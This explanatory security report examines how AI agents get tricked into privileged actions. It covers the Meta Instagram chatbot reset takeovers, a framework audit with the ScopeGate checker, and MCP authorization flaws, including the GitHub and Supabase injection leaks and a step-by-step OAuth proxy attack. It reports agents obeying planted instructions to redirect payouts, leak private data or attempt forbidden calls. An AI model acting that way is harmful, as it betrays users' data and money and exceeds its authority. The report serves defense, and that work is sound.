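In spring 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by getting Meta's support chatbot to send password resets to email addresses they supplied. They needed little more than an account's username and an internet connection that seemed to come from the owner's area, whereas the ServiceNow attack had required a shared secret and an administrator's email address.

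### What a reset link gives away

A password reset link lets whoever opens it choose a new password. Anyone who can control where Instagram sends the link can therefore take over the account, unless another check stops them at login.

Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026), a guide based on Meta's help pages, describes Instagram's ordinary recovery process. A user who has forgotten a password enters a username, email address or phone number, and Instagram sends a link by email or text message. The link goes to contact details already on file, so a stranger can start the process for any account but can't finish it.

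An owner who has lost access to those contact details can give Instagram a new email address, but must then prove ownership another way. If the account contains photos of the owner, Instagram asks for a video selfie in which they turn their head. It sends a reset link to the new address only after approving the video. Meta prefers video because people can digitally alter photos and identity documents. For accounts without photos of the owner, Meta's support service asks for the original email address or phone number and the type of device that created the account. These answers are weaker evidence because someone else may know or guess them. Infobae described the process in November 2026, so some details may have differed in the spring.

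The rule behind all this is short. Let V(a) be the contact details on file for account a before the request arrives. Instagram should send a reset link for a to an address e only if:

- e is in V(a); or
- the caller has separately proved that they own a.

### The same operation in a chat

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025. In March 2026 it said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would let the assistant reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report of the attacks. The assistant met a need, since Instagram users had long struggled to reach a human when they lost an account.

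Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the recovery system High Touch Support. People locked out of Instagram could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta says the system should have rejected any email address not associated with the account, but it sent the link to such addresses anyway. It therefore carried out the reset when neither condition of the rule was met.

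Videos that hackers shared on Telegram show a slightly different sequence. *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes a hacker who asked the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address. After the hacker entered the code in the chat, a button to reset the password appeared. TechCrunch, which published the report, confirmed that the code had reached the hacker's mailbox.

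The code proved that the caller could read mail at the new address, but not that they owned the account.

The hackers also used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from the owner's usual area. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports that this avoided Instagram's automatic protections, while Quartz (2026) reports that the support system used location to authenticate callers. In either case, location is poor evidence of ownership, because anyone can find out where a public figure lives. In its March announcement, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had claimed that its AI could prevent takeovers by detecting a new location together with a changed password and an edited profile, but the VPN hid the new location.

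### How many accounts, and for how long

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery by Meta to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. The starting date is uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March, but Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, say hackers discovered it in May. 17 April may be the date of the earliest misuse Meta could find.

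Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. According to its letter to Nebraska, the count includes users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts.

In The New York Times, Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. Hackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Hackers may have reset the passwords for these accounts but been unable to log in, since Engadget reports that they also requested resets for accounts with two-factor authentication. If so, the two totals are consistent, because the larger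 one counts all misuse of the reset function and not just probable takeovers.

The hackers took the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, and the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They posted pro-Iranian messages on both. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe also lost accounts. Other targets were valuable for their short usernames. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers claimed that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

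Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links it had produced. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again before using them. The internal documents describe a narrower shutdown, in which Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other support products running. Both descriptions can be true if that experiment was the tool Meta told the states it had disabled.

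Some users reported hijackings after Meta had declared the problem solved on 1 June. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relays a Telegram channel's claim that Meta had removed only the button that opened the chat, and that other programs could still reach the assistant through its API. This would have been nominal gating in its simplest form, but the claim is unconfirmed. Meta's clean-up may also have caused some of the later password notices, which a spokesman had warned users to expect.

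### Whether the hackers persuaded the assistant

Most press accounts describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos called the incident a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

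Meta disputes this, saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a "separate code path" stopped the system from verifying the address. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The New York Times that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

The published evidence fits Meta's explanation better. The caller in the video that 404 Media describes made a plain request, without a false story or hidden instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, argues that this hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to a recovery process that the bot could complete in one go. An honest user who had changed email provider might have typed the same words, so a model that was harder to manipulate would not have flagged them as suspicious.

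Meta's wording still favors its product. The company had to answer to regulators and had AI support products to sell, so it had reasons to separate "the tool" from the code that failed. But Meta built both, and to the owner of a stolen account they were parts of one recovery system. The letter doesn't include the assistant's instructions. Meta may have told the model to confirm ownership, in which case the model failed too.

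But under either explanation, the function that sends reset links accepted an address without checking it against the account's records. If the hackers did persuade the assistant, it was a confused deputy, because it could start a reset for accounts its callers didn't own. A check inside the function would have stopped the hackers whether they persuaded the model or it handled their request as Meta intended.

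Human support staff need the same check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how intruders entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 by impersonating an employee and persuading the IT help desk to reset that person's credentials. The company suspended online clothing and home orders for 46 days and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. The paper recommends that staff verify such requests without relying on facts an attacker can research. It also recommends separating the help desk's authority from the authority to grant access, so that persuading one employee isn't enough to get in.

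Automation mainly changes the scale of the mistake. A help-desk employee who wrongly approves one request may become suspicious by the tenth, but Meta's system could repeat the error for anyone who asked, at any hour, until somebody noticed.

### What the repair has to cover

Training the assistant to refuse more requests, or adding a second model to judge them, would address only persuasion, and attackers could keep trying different wording on different accounts. Comparing addresses in ordinary code doesn't depend on wording. Meta said that before relaunching the tool, it would add such a check by making the Instagram recovery entry point verify the address against existing account information. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

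Complete mediation would mean running the comparison in the function that sends the link rather than at one entry point, so that it covers every chat or program that can request a reset.

The comparison also depends on what counts as "existing account information." In the videos, the caller first asked the assistant to link a new address to the account. If linking requires no proof of ownership, an attacker could add an address just before the comparison, and it would then pass as existing information. V(a) in the rule therefore has to contain the details on file before the request, and adding an address should require as much proof as resetting a password. Meta's letter discusses only resets sent to unassociated addresses, so it is unclear whether the repair would cover linking.

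A strict comparison would lock out owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among those most in need of help. The assistant could still explain the video selfie to them and collect the recording, as long as a separate system decided whether it was sufficient. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, similarly argues in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) that an AI tool that can trigger password resets needs the same access controls as any other privileged system.

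It is unclear how much of the repair Meta has carried out. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a later Swedish report, says the same function is due to reach more countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of how companies disclose AI risks, classes the change in Meta's disclosures after the incident as "Revised, unspecific".

### Why two-factor authentication held

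Meta says that after a reset, the hackers could log in only if the owner hadn't enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against accounts with a second factor. They had little reason to understate what they could do, so their statement supports Meta's. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to clarify that hackers had used resets to target accounts with two-factor authentication but hadn't compromised them.

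The second factor worked because the reset changed only the password. The attacker still had to log in, and Instagram required a code that the owner's phone received or generated. The ServiceNow attacker, by contrast, never had to log in as the existing administrator.

The protection depended on the two checks being independent. Suppose an attacker gets past the recovery check with probability q, and then gets past the second factor with probability r. The chance of a takeover is q × r. The missing comparison raised q to nearly 1 for anyone who knew the method, but r stayed low. If the assistant had also been able to replace the owner's phone number or turn off the second factor, the same flaw could have raised r to nearly 1 as well. Meta may face pressure to add such a feature, because people lose phones as well as passwords. Instagram already offers backup codes for this purpose, which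 owners can use without the assistant having to verify their identity.

However, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said that somebody took over one of her secondary accounts even though it had two-factor authentication. Meta's count of 20,225 accounts can't confirm or rule this out, because it includes only accounts without a second factor. The thief may have used another method, so her case alone doesn't show that this one worked. Still, her report makes it safer to conclude that two-factor authentication stopped most of these attacks than that it stopped all of them.

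Two-factor authentication was optional, so it protected only the owners who had turned it on, and a stranger could still reset their passwords. Checking the address against the account's records would have prevented these resets for every owner, without anyone having to change a setting.

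## Agent frameworks: showing a tool is not the same as authorizing a call

Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that passes messages to the model and runs the tools it calls. Popular frameworks check that a tool exists, but leave the developer to check whether the model may use it on a given account or for a given amount. An agent built on one can therefore have the same gap as Meta's reset function, which sent links to addresses that had not been checked against the account's records.

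### From the model's reply to the tool's action

Suppose a shop builds a support agent with two tools. One issues refunds, and the other changes the payout account, the bank account that receives the shop's income. A typical framework handles a tool call in four steps:

1. It gives the model a list of tools, with a schema for each that sets out the arguments the tool takes and their types.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and a value for each argument, such as an account number.
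3. The framework looks up the name in its own table of tools and usually compares the arguments with the schema.
4. It runs the tool with the model's values.

Tool gating acts at steps 1 and 3. If the developer leaves out the payout tool, the model doesn't see it, and if a reply names it anyway, the framework finds no match in the table. The schema catches a missing account number or text where an amount should be. Per-call authorization would have to come between steps 3 and 4, when the framework has the call's values but hasn't yet acted on them.

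### What the audit found

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, published an audit of three products at fixed versions of their public code. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general frameworks for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payments company Stripe. He examined whether each product, by default, checks the actual argument values before the tool acts, and whether that check is deterministic (the same call and policy always give the same answer) and fail-closed (it refuses the call if anything goes wrong). All three products had tool gating, but none ran such a check by default.

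LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool, validate the form of its input in common cases, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that the framework calls on events such as a tool starting, but a callback's return value doesn't block the tool call. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message to the model without raising a security event, so an attempt to use an unauthorized tool looks the same as a misspelled tool name.

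The Stripe toolkit poses the greatest risk because it can move money. A developer can choose which actions it offers and give it a restricted API key. But according to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, a key's permissions are set by type of record and type of request, so a key can allow refunds, but its permissions don't limit them to $50 or to certain customers. Within those permissions, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

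Mellafe Zuvic also tested the gap in running code. He wrote a reply asking to change the payout account to an attacker's and gave it to LangChain's normal dispatch, which made the change in a mock payment system. LlamaIndex did the same. Because no model produced the reply, the test shows how the frameworks treat a bad call but not how often a model makes one.

One person conducted the audit, and he also wrote the tool he proposes as a remedy. He tested no live service, did not examine the server that Stripe hosts for agents, and claims no CVE. The finding is narrow, but anyone can check it against the same public code, and the companies' documentation broadly supports it.

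### Whose job the check is

LangChain doesn't consider the missing check a vulnerability. The disclosure programme it launched in July 2026 excludes prompt injection unless it exploits a flaw in the framework's code. LangChain's reason is that frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". The programme also excludes flaws in a developer's own code. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to give agents narrow permissions and to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow.

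This division of labour makes sense because LangChain's developers can't know which bank accounts belong to a shop. But narrow permissions don't solve the problem, because a refund agent needs permission to issue refunds. LangChain could refuse to run a tool that moves money until the developer had either written a rule for it or explicitly declined to. This would annoy developers building prototypes, but fewer of them would leave out the check by accident. Many Google customers, for example, kept the unsafe default of unrestricted API keys.

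In LangChain, a developer can put an authorization check in a wrapper that runs around each tool and receives the concrete call before the tool does. Wrappers can also change a call before passing it on, so the check has to be in the last wrapper before the tool. Otherwise, it may approve different values from the ones the tool receives.

LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes a component that pauses calls to selected tools until a person approves, edits or rejects them. A developer can add a condition on the arguments, for example to pause only refunds above $100. This comes close to per-call authorization, but tools the developer hasn't listed run without review.

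The condition can also override a reviewer's decision. LangChain evaluates it again after the reviewer answers, and if it no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, a shop might pause refunds only outside office hours. If an agent requests a refund at 8:55 and a manager rejects it at 9:05, after the office has opened, the refund would still go through. LangChain warns developers in its documentation that the condition must give the same result both times.

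In LlamaIndex, a tool's author can build human confirmation into the tool. According to LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop*, the tool sends a request for input and waits for the reply. The check then covers every agent that uses the tool, but only if the author included it.

Stripe goes further by putting checks on its own servers. Its *Set up two-party approvals* describes a kind of API key that customers can tag as belonging to an agent. By default, a refund, payout or outbound transfer requested with such a key needs a person's approval. Owners can add conditions based on the amount, who is acting and the number of requests in a given period, and can block an action outright.

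Stripe enforces these rules where the money moves, so they apply whether the request comes from its toolkit, another framework or a script the agent wrote. Enforcing them there is much closer to complete mediation than a check in the framework. Stripe also doesn't let users approve their own requests, whereas the ServiceNow attacker could confirm an action in the same conversation where it was requested.

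The default rules apply only to keys tagged as belonging to an agent, and the owner can change or delete them. They also don't cover changes to bank account details. Stripe lets owners require approval for these changes, but the shop in the example would have to add that rule.

On Stripe's hosted server for agents, choosing which tools a model sees gives a developer little control over individual actions. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a single tool handles most of the actions that create, change or delete something. If the developer shows the model this tool, the model can propose a refund as easily as a new product description. Stripe therefore requires human confirmation for particular actions, such as refunds, rather than for the whole tool.

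### Five checks on one call

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that decides whether each call may go from the model to the tool. It compares the call with a policy written by the operator, the company or person running the agent. No model takes part in the decision. ScopeGate has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value from its approved set.
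3. **Money ceiling.** For tools that move money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit.
4. **Idempotency.** If the policy requires an idempotency key, the trusted context must contain one. This is a unique label that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request, so that it doesn't pay twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every earlier stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

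Suppose the shop's policy approves payouts only to the shop's own account. A supplier's email contains planted text about a change of bank, and the model proposes switching payouts to the attacker's account. The call passes the scope stage because the policy lists the payout tool. Although the attacker's account number has the right format, the account isn't approved, so the call fails at authorization and the tool never runs.

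The model then proposes a $5,000 refund to a verified customer. This call passes the first two stages and fails at the third because it exceeds the limit. A $150 refund to the same customer, with an idempotency key, would pass all five stages.

An operator would need to cover two gaps in the published algorithm. First, it checks each call separately, so 25 refunds of $200, each with its own key, would pass and cost the shop the same $5,000. A limit on the number or total value of refunds, like Stripe's condition on request rates, would address this. Second, the authorization stage checks only the arguments that the operator chose to restrict. The algorithm refuses tools missing from the policy by default, but it accepts any value for an argument the policy leaves out. For example, if the policy restricts the customer but not the web address to which a payment page sends people afterwards,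 the model can put any address there.

ScopeGate also has to be on every path to the tools. An operator can run it inside the application, as a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. But if the agent can run its own scripts and find the shop's Stripe key in its environment, it can call Stripe without going through ScopeGate. The operator has to keep the key out of the agent's reach or enforce the rule at Stripe.

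### Why the model must not write the approved list

If the shop kept its approved payout accounts in a database that the agent could edit with another tool, planted text could get the agent to add the attacker's account and then request the payout change. The second call would pass because the attacker's account would now be on the list. Meta's repair would have the same weakness if a caller could link a new email address just before the system compared addresses.

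Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model may help write the policy is meant to guard against this danger. The policy must also stay the same for the whole conversation, so the agent's software can't refresh it from a source the model can influence.

Under this rule, if the shop really does change banks, a person has to update the list by another route, and the agent can use the new account only in a later conversation. That is acceptable for payout accounts, which rarely change, but the rule is harder to apply to refunds, because a busy shop gains new customers all day. The approved set would probably have to come from the order system, and the shop would then have to make sure no agent could create a false order.

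In return, ScopeGate's check doesn't depend on why the model proposed a bad call. It would refuse the payout to the attacker's account whether the cause was planted text, a backdoor trained into the model, or an ordinary mistake, so the operator doesn't have to detect the cause first.

### What the tests showed

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 unauthorized calls written in advance, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Some disguised an account number with extra spaces, invisible characters or lookalike letters. Others used the wrong type of value, a slightly different tool name or a strange amount. Any exact comparison should reject most of these, since a lookalike account number is still a different number. The test therefore mainly checks for programming errors.

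It found one in an earlier prototype. Computers use a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The prototype's simple comparison of the amount with the limit let NaN through. A rule that refuses a refund only when

amount > limit

has this flaw, because any such comparison with NaN is false, so the rule never refuses it. The corrected version instead allows a refund only when the amount is finite and

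0 ≤ amount ≤ limit.

NaN fails this test. A payment service might well have rejected such a refund anyway, but the bug shows that deterministic code can still be wrong. Stating what the program may allow is safer than listing what it should refuse.

In a second test, a language model, GLM-5.2, attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the attempts were independent samples, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. A longer attack or a more capable attacker might also succeed where GLM-5.2 failed.

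ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test with two models. A shop can learn very little from this about how often the policy would block real work, because by the same calculation ten successes are consistent with a false refusal rate of up to about 26%. The test also used calls the policy was written to handle, while in practice false refusals are more likely with a new supplier or an unusually large refund.

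The need for such a check depends partly on how often models propose unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models, in which planted text presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagships. The attempts took place in a sandbox, where they could do no harm.

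He argues that companies are likely to use the cheaper models for high-volume agents, though he doesn't know which models any company runs. The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but some flagships had high rates. He gives no confidence interval for either average, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to the newest models.

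In a separate comparison of wordings for the planted text, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorized action in about 3% of trials when the text was a crude demand and in 46% when it described the action as part of the task. A company that tests its agent only against crude demands could badly underestimate the risk.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a design in which the prompt tells the model that high-risk calls need a signed token, and a separate program blocks any that lack one. When the researchers put a forged record in the model's context, GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call in every trial, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, never did. This adds to the evidence that a model's price is an unreliable guide to whether it will follow such a rule. The separate program stopped every unauthorized call, but the researchers point out that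 this follows from its design. The more informative result is that several of the models attempted the call despite the rule in the prompt.

### A permitted call for the wrong purpose

Checking a call's values doesn't establish whether it serves the user's purpose. Suppose a customer's message contains planted text that gets the agent to refund $150 for an item the customer never returned. The tool is on the list, the customer is verified and the amount is below the limit, so ScopeGate allows the refund. The shop could add a rule requiring a matching return in its warehouse records, but somebody has to think of each such rule, and the relevant facts may not be in any database.

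Some arguments also can't be usefully limited to a list of approved values. An operator can approve the recipients of an email, but not every sentence the agent might write to them. If the agent has read a confidential file, it could put the contents in a message to an approved recipient. ScopeGate doesn't check the agent's replies to users, so the agent could also reveal the contents there without calling a tool.

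Other designs record where information came from or separate planning from execution. *ToolFence* (2026), for example, can require an argument's value to come from the user or from a particular tool's output. This could stop an agent from taking an account number from a stranger's email, even if that number is on the approved list.

A human reviewer can consider the purpose of a call, but needs reliable information to do so. Stripe lets the agent's software attach a reason to an approval request, such as a customer's request for support. If the agent writes that reason after reading planted text, the reviewer may see the attacker's explanation in the agent's words. For the $150 refund, the reviewer would have to check the shop's own record of returns.

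## The Model Context Protocol: whose authority a tool server uses

Many agents reach tools such as the shop's refund service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The tools run in a separate program called an MCP server, which may belong to another company and serve many agents at once. When the server acts, it may use the user's permissions, its own, or those of whoever logged in earlier.

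The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026 and is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The original version didn't require authentication.

### Who holds which credential

Suppose Maria asks her coding assistant to summarize the open issues in a project on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The assistant passes the request to an MCP server, and the server calls GitHub. This takes three credentials:

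1. Maria proves who she is to an authorization server, the service that grants permissions, with a password and perhaps a second factor.
2. The assistant sends the MCP server an access token, a string that shows Maria has given the assistant some of her permissions.
3. The MCP server sends GitHub another credential, such as a second access token or a fixed API key.

GitHub receives only the last of these. It can check what that credential permits, but it can't see what Maria typed.

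Access tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A token's scopes are the kinds of operation it permits, such as reading files but not changing them. Its audience is the service meant to accept it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the assistant gets its token. The assistant first contacts the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the request and identifies the authorization server to use. The assistant opens the authorization server's login page in Maria's browser, where she logs in and approves the assistant's access. The authorization server then sends the assistant a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for a token.

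If the assistant later tries something its token doesn't cover, the MCP server refuses the request and lists the scopes required. The assistant can then request a new token, and under the specification it should ask for its old scopes along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. As a result, an assistant's permissions tend to grow during a long task. For example, an assistant that had to change one file in the morning may still be able to change files in the afternoon, when it reads a stranger's comment.

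All of this is optional, even for servers on the public internet. The specification also recommends that servers running on the user's own computer take credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth. This gives those servers ambient authority.

### Accepting only tokens for this server

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject tokens meant for any other service. To make this possible, the assistant must name the intended server when it requests a token.

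Suppose Maria's company has one authorization server for both its calendar and its payroll, and an attacker has taken over the calendar's MCP server. When Maria's assistant connects to the calendar, the attacker receives a valid token in her name. If the payroll server checked only that the token was genuine and unexpired, the attacker could use it to look up her salary. With the audience check, the payroll server rejects the token because it was issued for the calendar. Google's map keys had no such limit unless the owner added one.

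Put exactly, a server m should carry out an operation o for a token t only if:

- t is genuine and has not expired;
- m is in the audience of t; and
- the scopes of t include every scope that o needs.

The audience check depends partly on the authorization server, which has to record the audience when it issues the token. Some authorization servers don't support this. In that case the MCP server must confirm another way that the token is meant for it, or refuse the token.

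### Keeping the client's token away from other services

The specification forbids the MCP server from forwarding the assistant's token to GitHub, though that would be simpler. The server must instead use a separate token issued by GitHub's own authorization server.

If GitHub accepted the assistant's token, the assistant could call GitHub directly and skip any limits in the MCP server. For example, a server whose only tool reads issues gives little protection if the assistant also holds a token that can delete the project. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding the token makes attacks harder to investigate, because requests may appear in the downstream service's logs under the wrong program.

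With separate tokens, the MCP server may hold downstream credentials for all its users, which makes it an attractive target. Hartman points out in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that the protocol doesn't cover how to store or manage these credentials. He proposes a broker that gives an agent a narrow token for each task, such as permission to read one set of metrics for 60 seconds. An attacker who hijacked the agent would then get one short-lived permission rather than every credential the agent might need. But the broker would still have to decide which requests to approve, and a hijacked agent could request more tokens.

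### A proxy that shares one identity

An MCP server that connects many agents to an outside service is called a proxy. The proxy may use a single client ID, the name under which a program registers with an authorization server, for all of its agents. The outside service then can't distinguish one agent's requests from another's, which can make the proxy a confused deputy.

Suppose a proxy connects agents to a file-storage service that Maria uses:

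1. Maria connects her assistant through the proxy and approves the storage service's consent page, which names the proxy.
2. The storage service leaves a cookie in her browser that records her approval of the proxy's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a program of their own with the proxy and gives an address they control for the reply. The proxy accepts registrations from anyone.
4. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts the login process for this program, and she clicks it.
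5. The storage service recognizes the cookie and the proxy's client ID, so it skips the consent page.
6. The proxy treats this as Maria's approval of the attacker's program and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy to read Maria's files.

The audience check doesn't help here, because the attacker's token was issued for the proxy. The ban on forwarding tokens doesn't help either, because the proxy uses its own token for the storage service. The fault is that the proxy applied Maria's approval of her assistant to another program. Hardy's compiler had a similar fault.

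The attack works only if the proxy uses one client ID for all programs, lets programs register themselves and doesn't get consent from users itself, and if the storage service keeps a record of earlier consent. The proxy's operator can't change that record, but can keep a list of the programs each user has approved and check it before contacting the storage service. In the example, Maria's list would include her assistant but not the attacker's program. The specification therefore requires such a proxy to get consent for each program separately. The consent page has to show the program's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the reply.

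The July 2026 revision also discourages open registration, although servers can still offer it for older software. Instead, a program's developer publishes a document at a web address, and that address serves as the program's ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes programs easier to identify, but an attacker can publish a document too, so Maria would still need to read the consent page.

### GitHub: one account for public and private code

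A server can follow all three rules and still help an attacker. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this kind of problem with GitHub's official MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes how a planted issue could make an agent leak data from private repositories.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a demonstration in which an agent could reach both a user's public repository and their private one because the MCP server used the user's own account. Anyone can file an issue in a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions, and the agent read it while working for the user. It then collected private information and published it in the public repository. GitHub's access controls did not block this because the account's owner was entitled to do all of it.

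The researchers told DevClass that the problem lay in the architecture, not in the server's code (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). Developers could prevent leaks by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes such leaks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have stopped this leak.

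It is unclear whether GitHub ever answered Invariant Labs. akhilesharora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page that promotes a small security project, found no reply and no CVE. GitHub did later add several protections, though they differ in how much they would have helped:

- **Secret scanning.** In August, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. This wouldn't catch ordinary private text, such as a description of an unannounced project.
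- **Lockdown mode.** In December, GitHub (2025) added an option that hides content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. GitHub defines trusted contributors as people who can change the repository's code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it also hides bug reports from the public, which may be the very thing a developer wants summarized.
- **Tool filtering.** In January, GitHub (2026) began hiding tools that the user's token doesn't permit. This doesn't reduce what the token itself can do.
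- **Read-only mode.** Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents this as an option for people who don't want to grant write permissions. It would have stopped the agent from publishing through GitHub, though not through any other tool it had.

The most direct protection is a token that covers only the public repository, since that was all the task required. GitHub would then enforce the limit itself, whatever the agent read and whichever server it used. But developers have to create different tokens for different tasks, and a single login to the whole account is much easier.

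Lockdown mode itself had a flaw in whose authority it used. An entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* explains that when one copy of the server handled several users, it made lockdown queries for all of them with the first user's credentials. The protection therefore relied on the permissions of someone who might have had nothing to do with the request.

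### Supabase: a credential that ignores the database's rules

Supabase hosts databases for app developers. Developers can use row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may see. For example, these rules can let an online shop's customers read only their own support tickets.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes a demonstration by the company General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses Supabase's MCP server, which connects to the database with a service credential that bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker. The agent follows them, reading private data from elsewhere in the database and writing it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

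The server gave the developer no access they didn't already have, but it let the attacker, who was only a customer, get around the row-level rules meant to restrict customers. Those rules still worked for anyone who came through the app. They didn't apply to the agent, which the attacker reached through the ticket, so they had become nominal gating for the customer tier.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) acknowledged that a default setup with row-level security could lead to such an attack. Soon after the demonstration, Supabase had said it was working on finer token permissions, clearer warnings and a model to detect planted instructions, which it admitted would be imperfect.

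Developers can also run Supabase's server in read-only mode or limit it to one project. Read-only mode would have helped here, because the agent couldn't have written the data into the ticket. Limiting the server to one project would have protected the developer's other projects, but not the private data, which was in the same database as the tickets. A better solution for this task would be a database credential that can read only the ticket table, because the agent then couldn't have read the private data even if it had followed the attacker's instructions.

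### What surveys of deployed servers found

Three studies from 2026 examined how MCP servers control access in practice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one an opening MCP message and counted 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these:

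- 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication;
- 29.00% required a fixed token or API key; and
- 30.45% used OAuth.

Most of the open servers that the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, a stranger could register a program with any return address, as the attacker does in the proxy example. In 72, the consent page didn't display the return address, so even a careful user couldn't have noticed the attacker's. These servers aren't typical, because the researchers chose only servers that let programs register themselves and had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better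 protected. They also didn't test whether servers check a token's audience or forward tokens, so the study doesn't show how many servers follow those two rules.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The gap may come partly from selection, because servers that let strangers in are easier to test. Both figures include servers protected by a fixed key, so they don't show how many are open to everyone. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. This is more worrying, because anyone who can run commands on a server can usually do far more than its developer intended. Of the servers he confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

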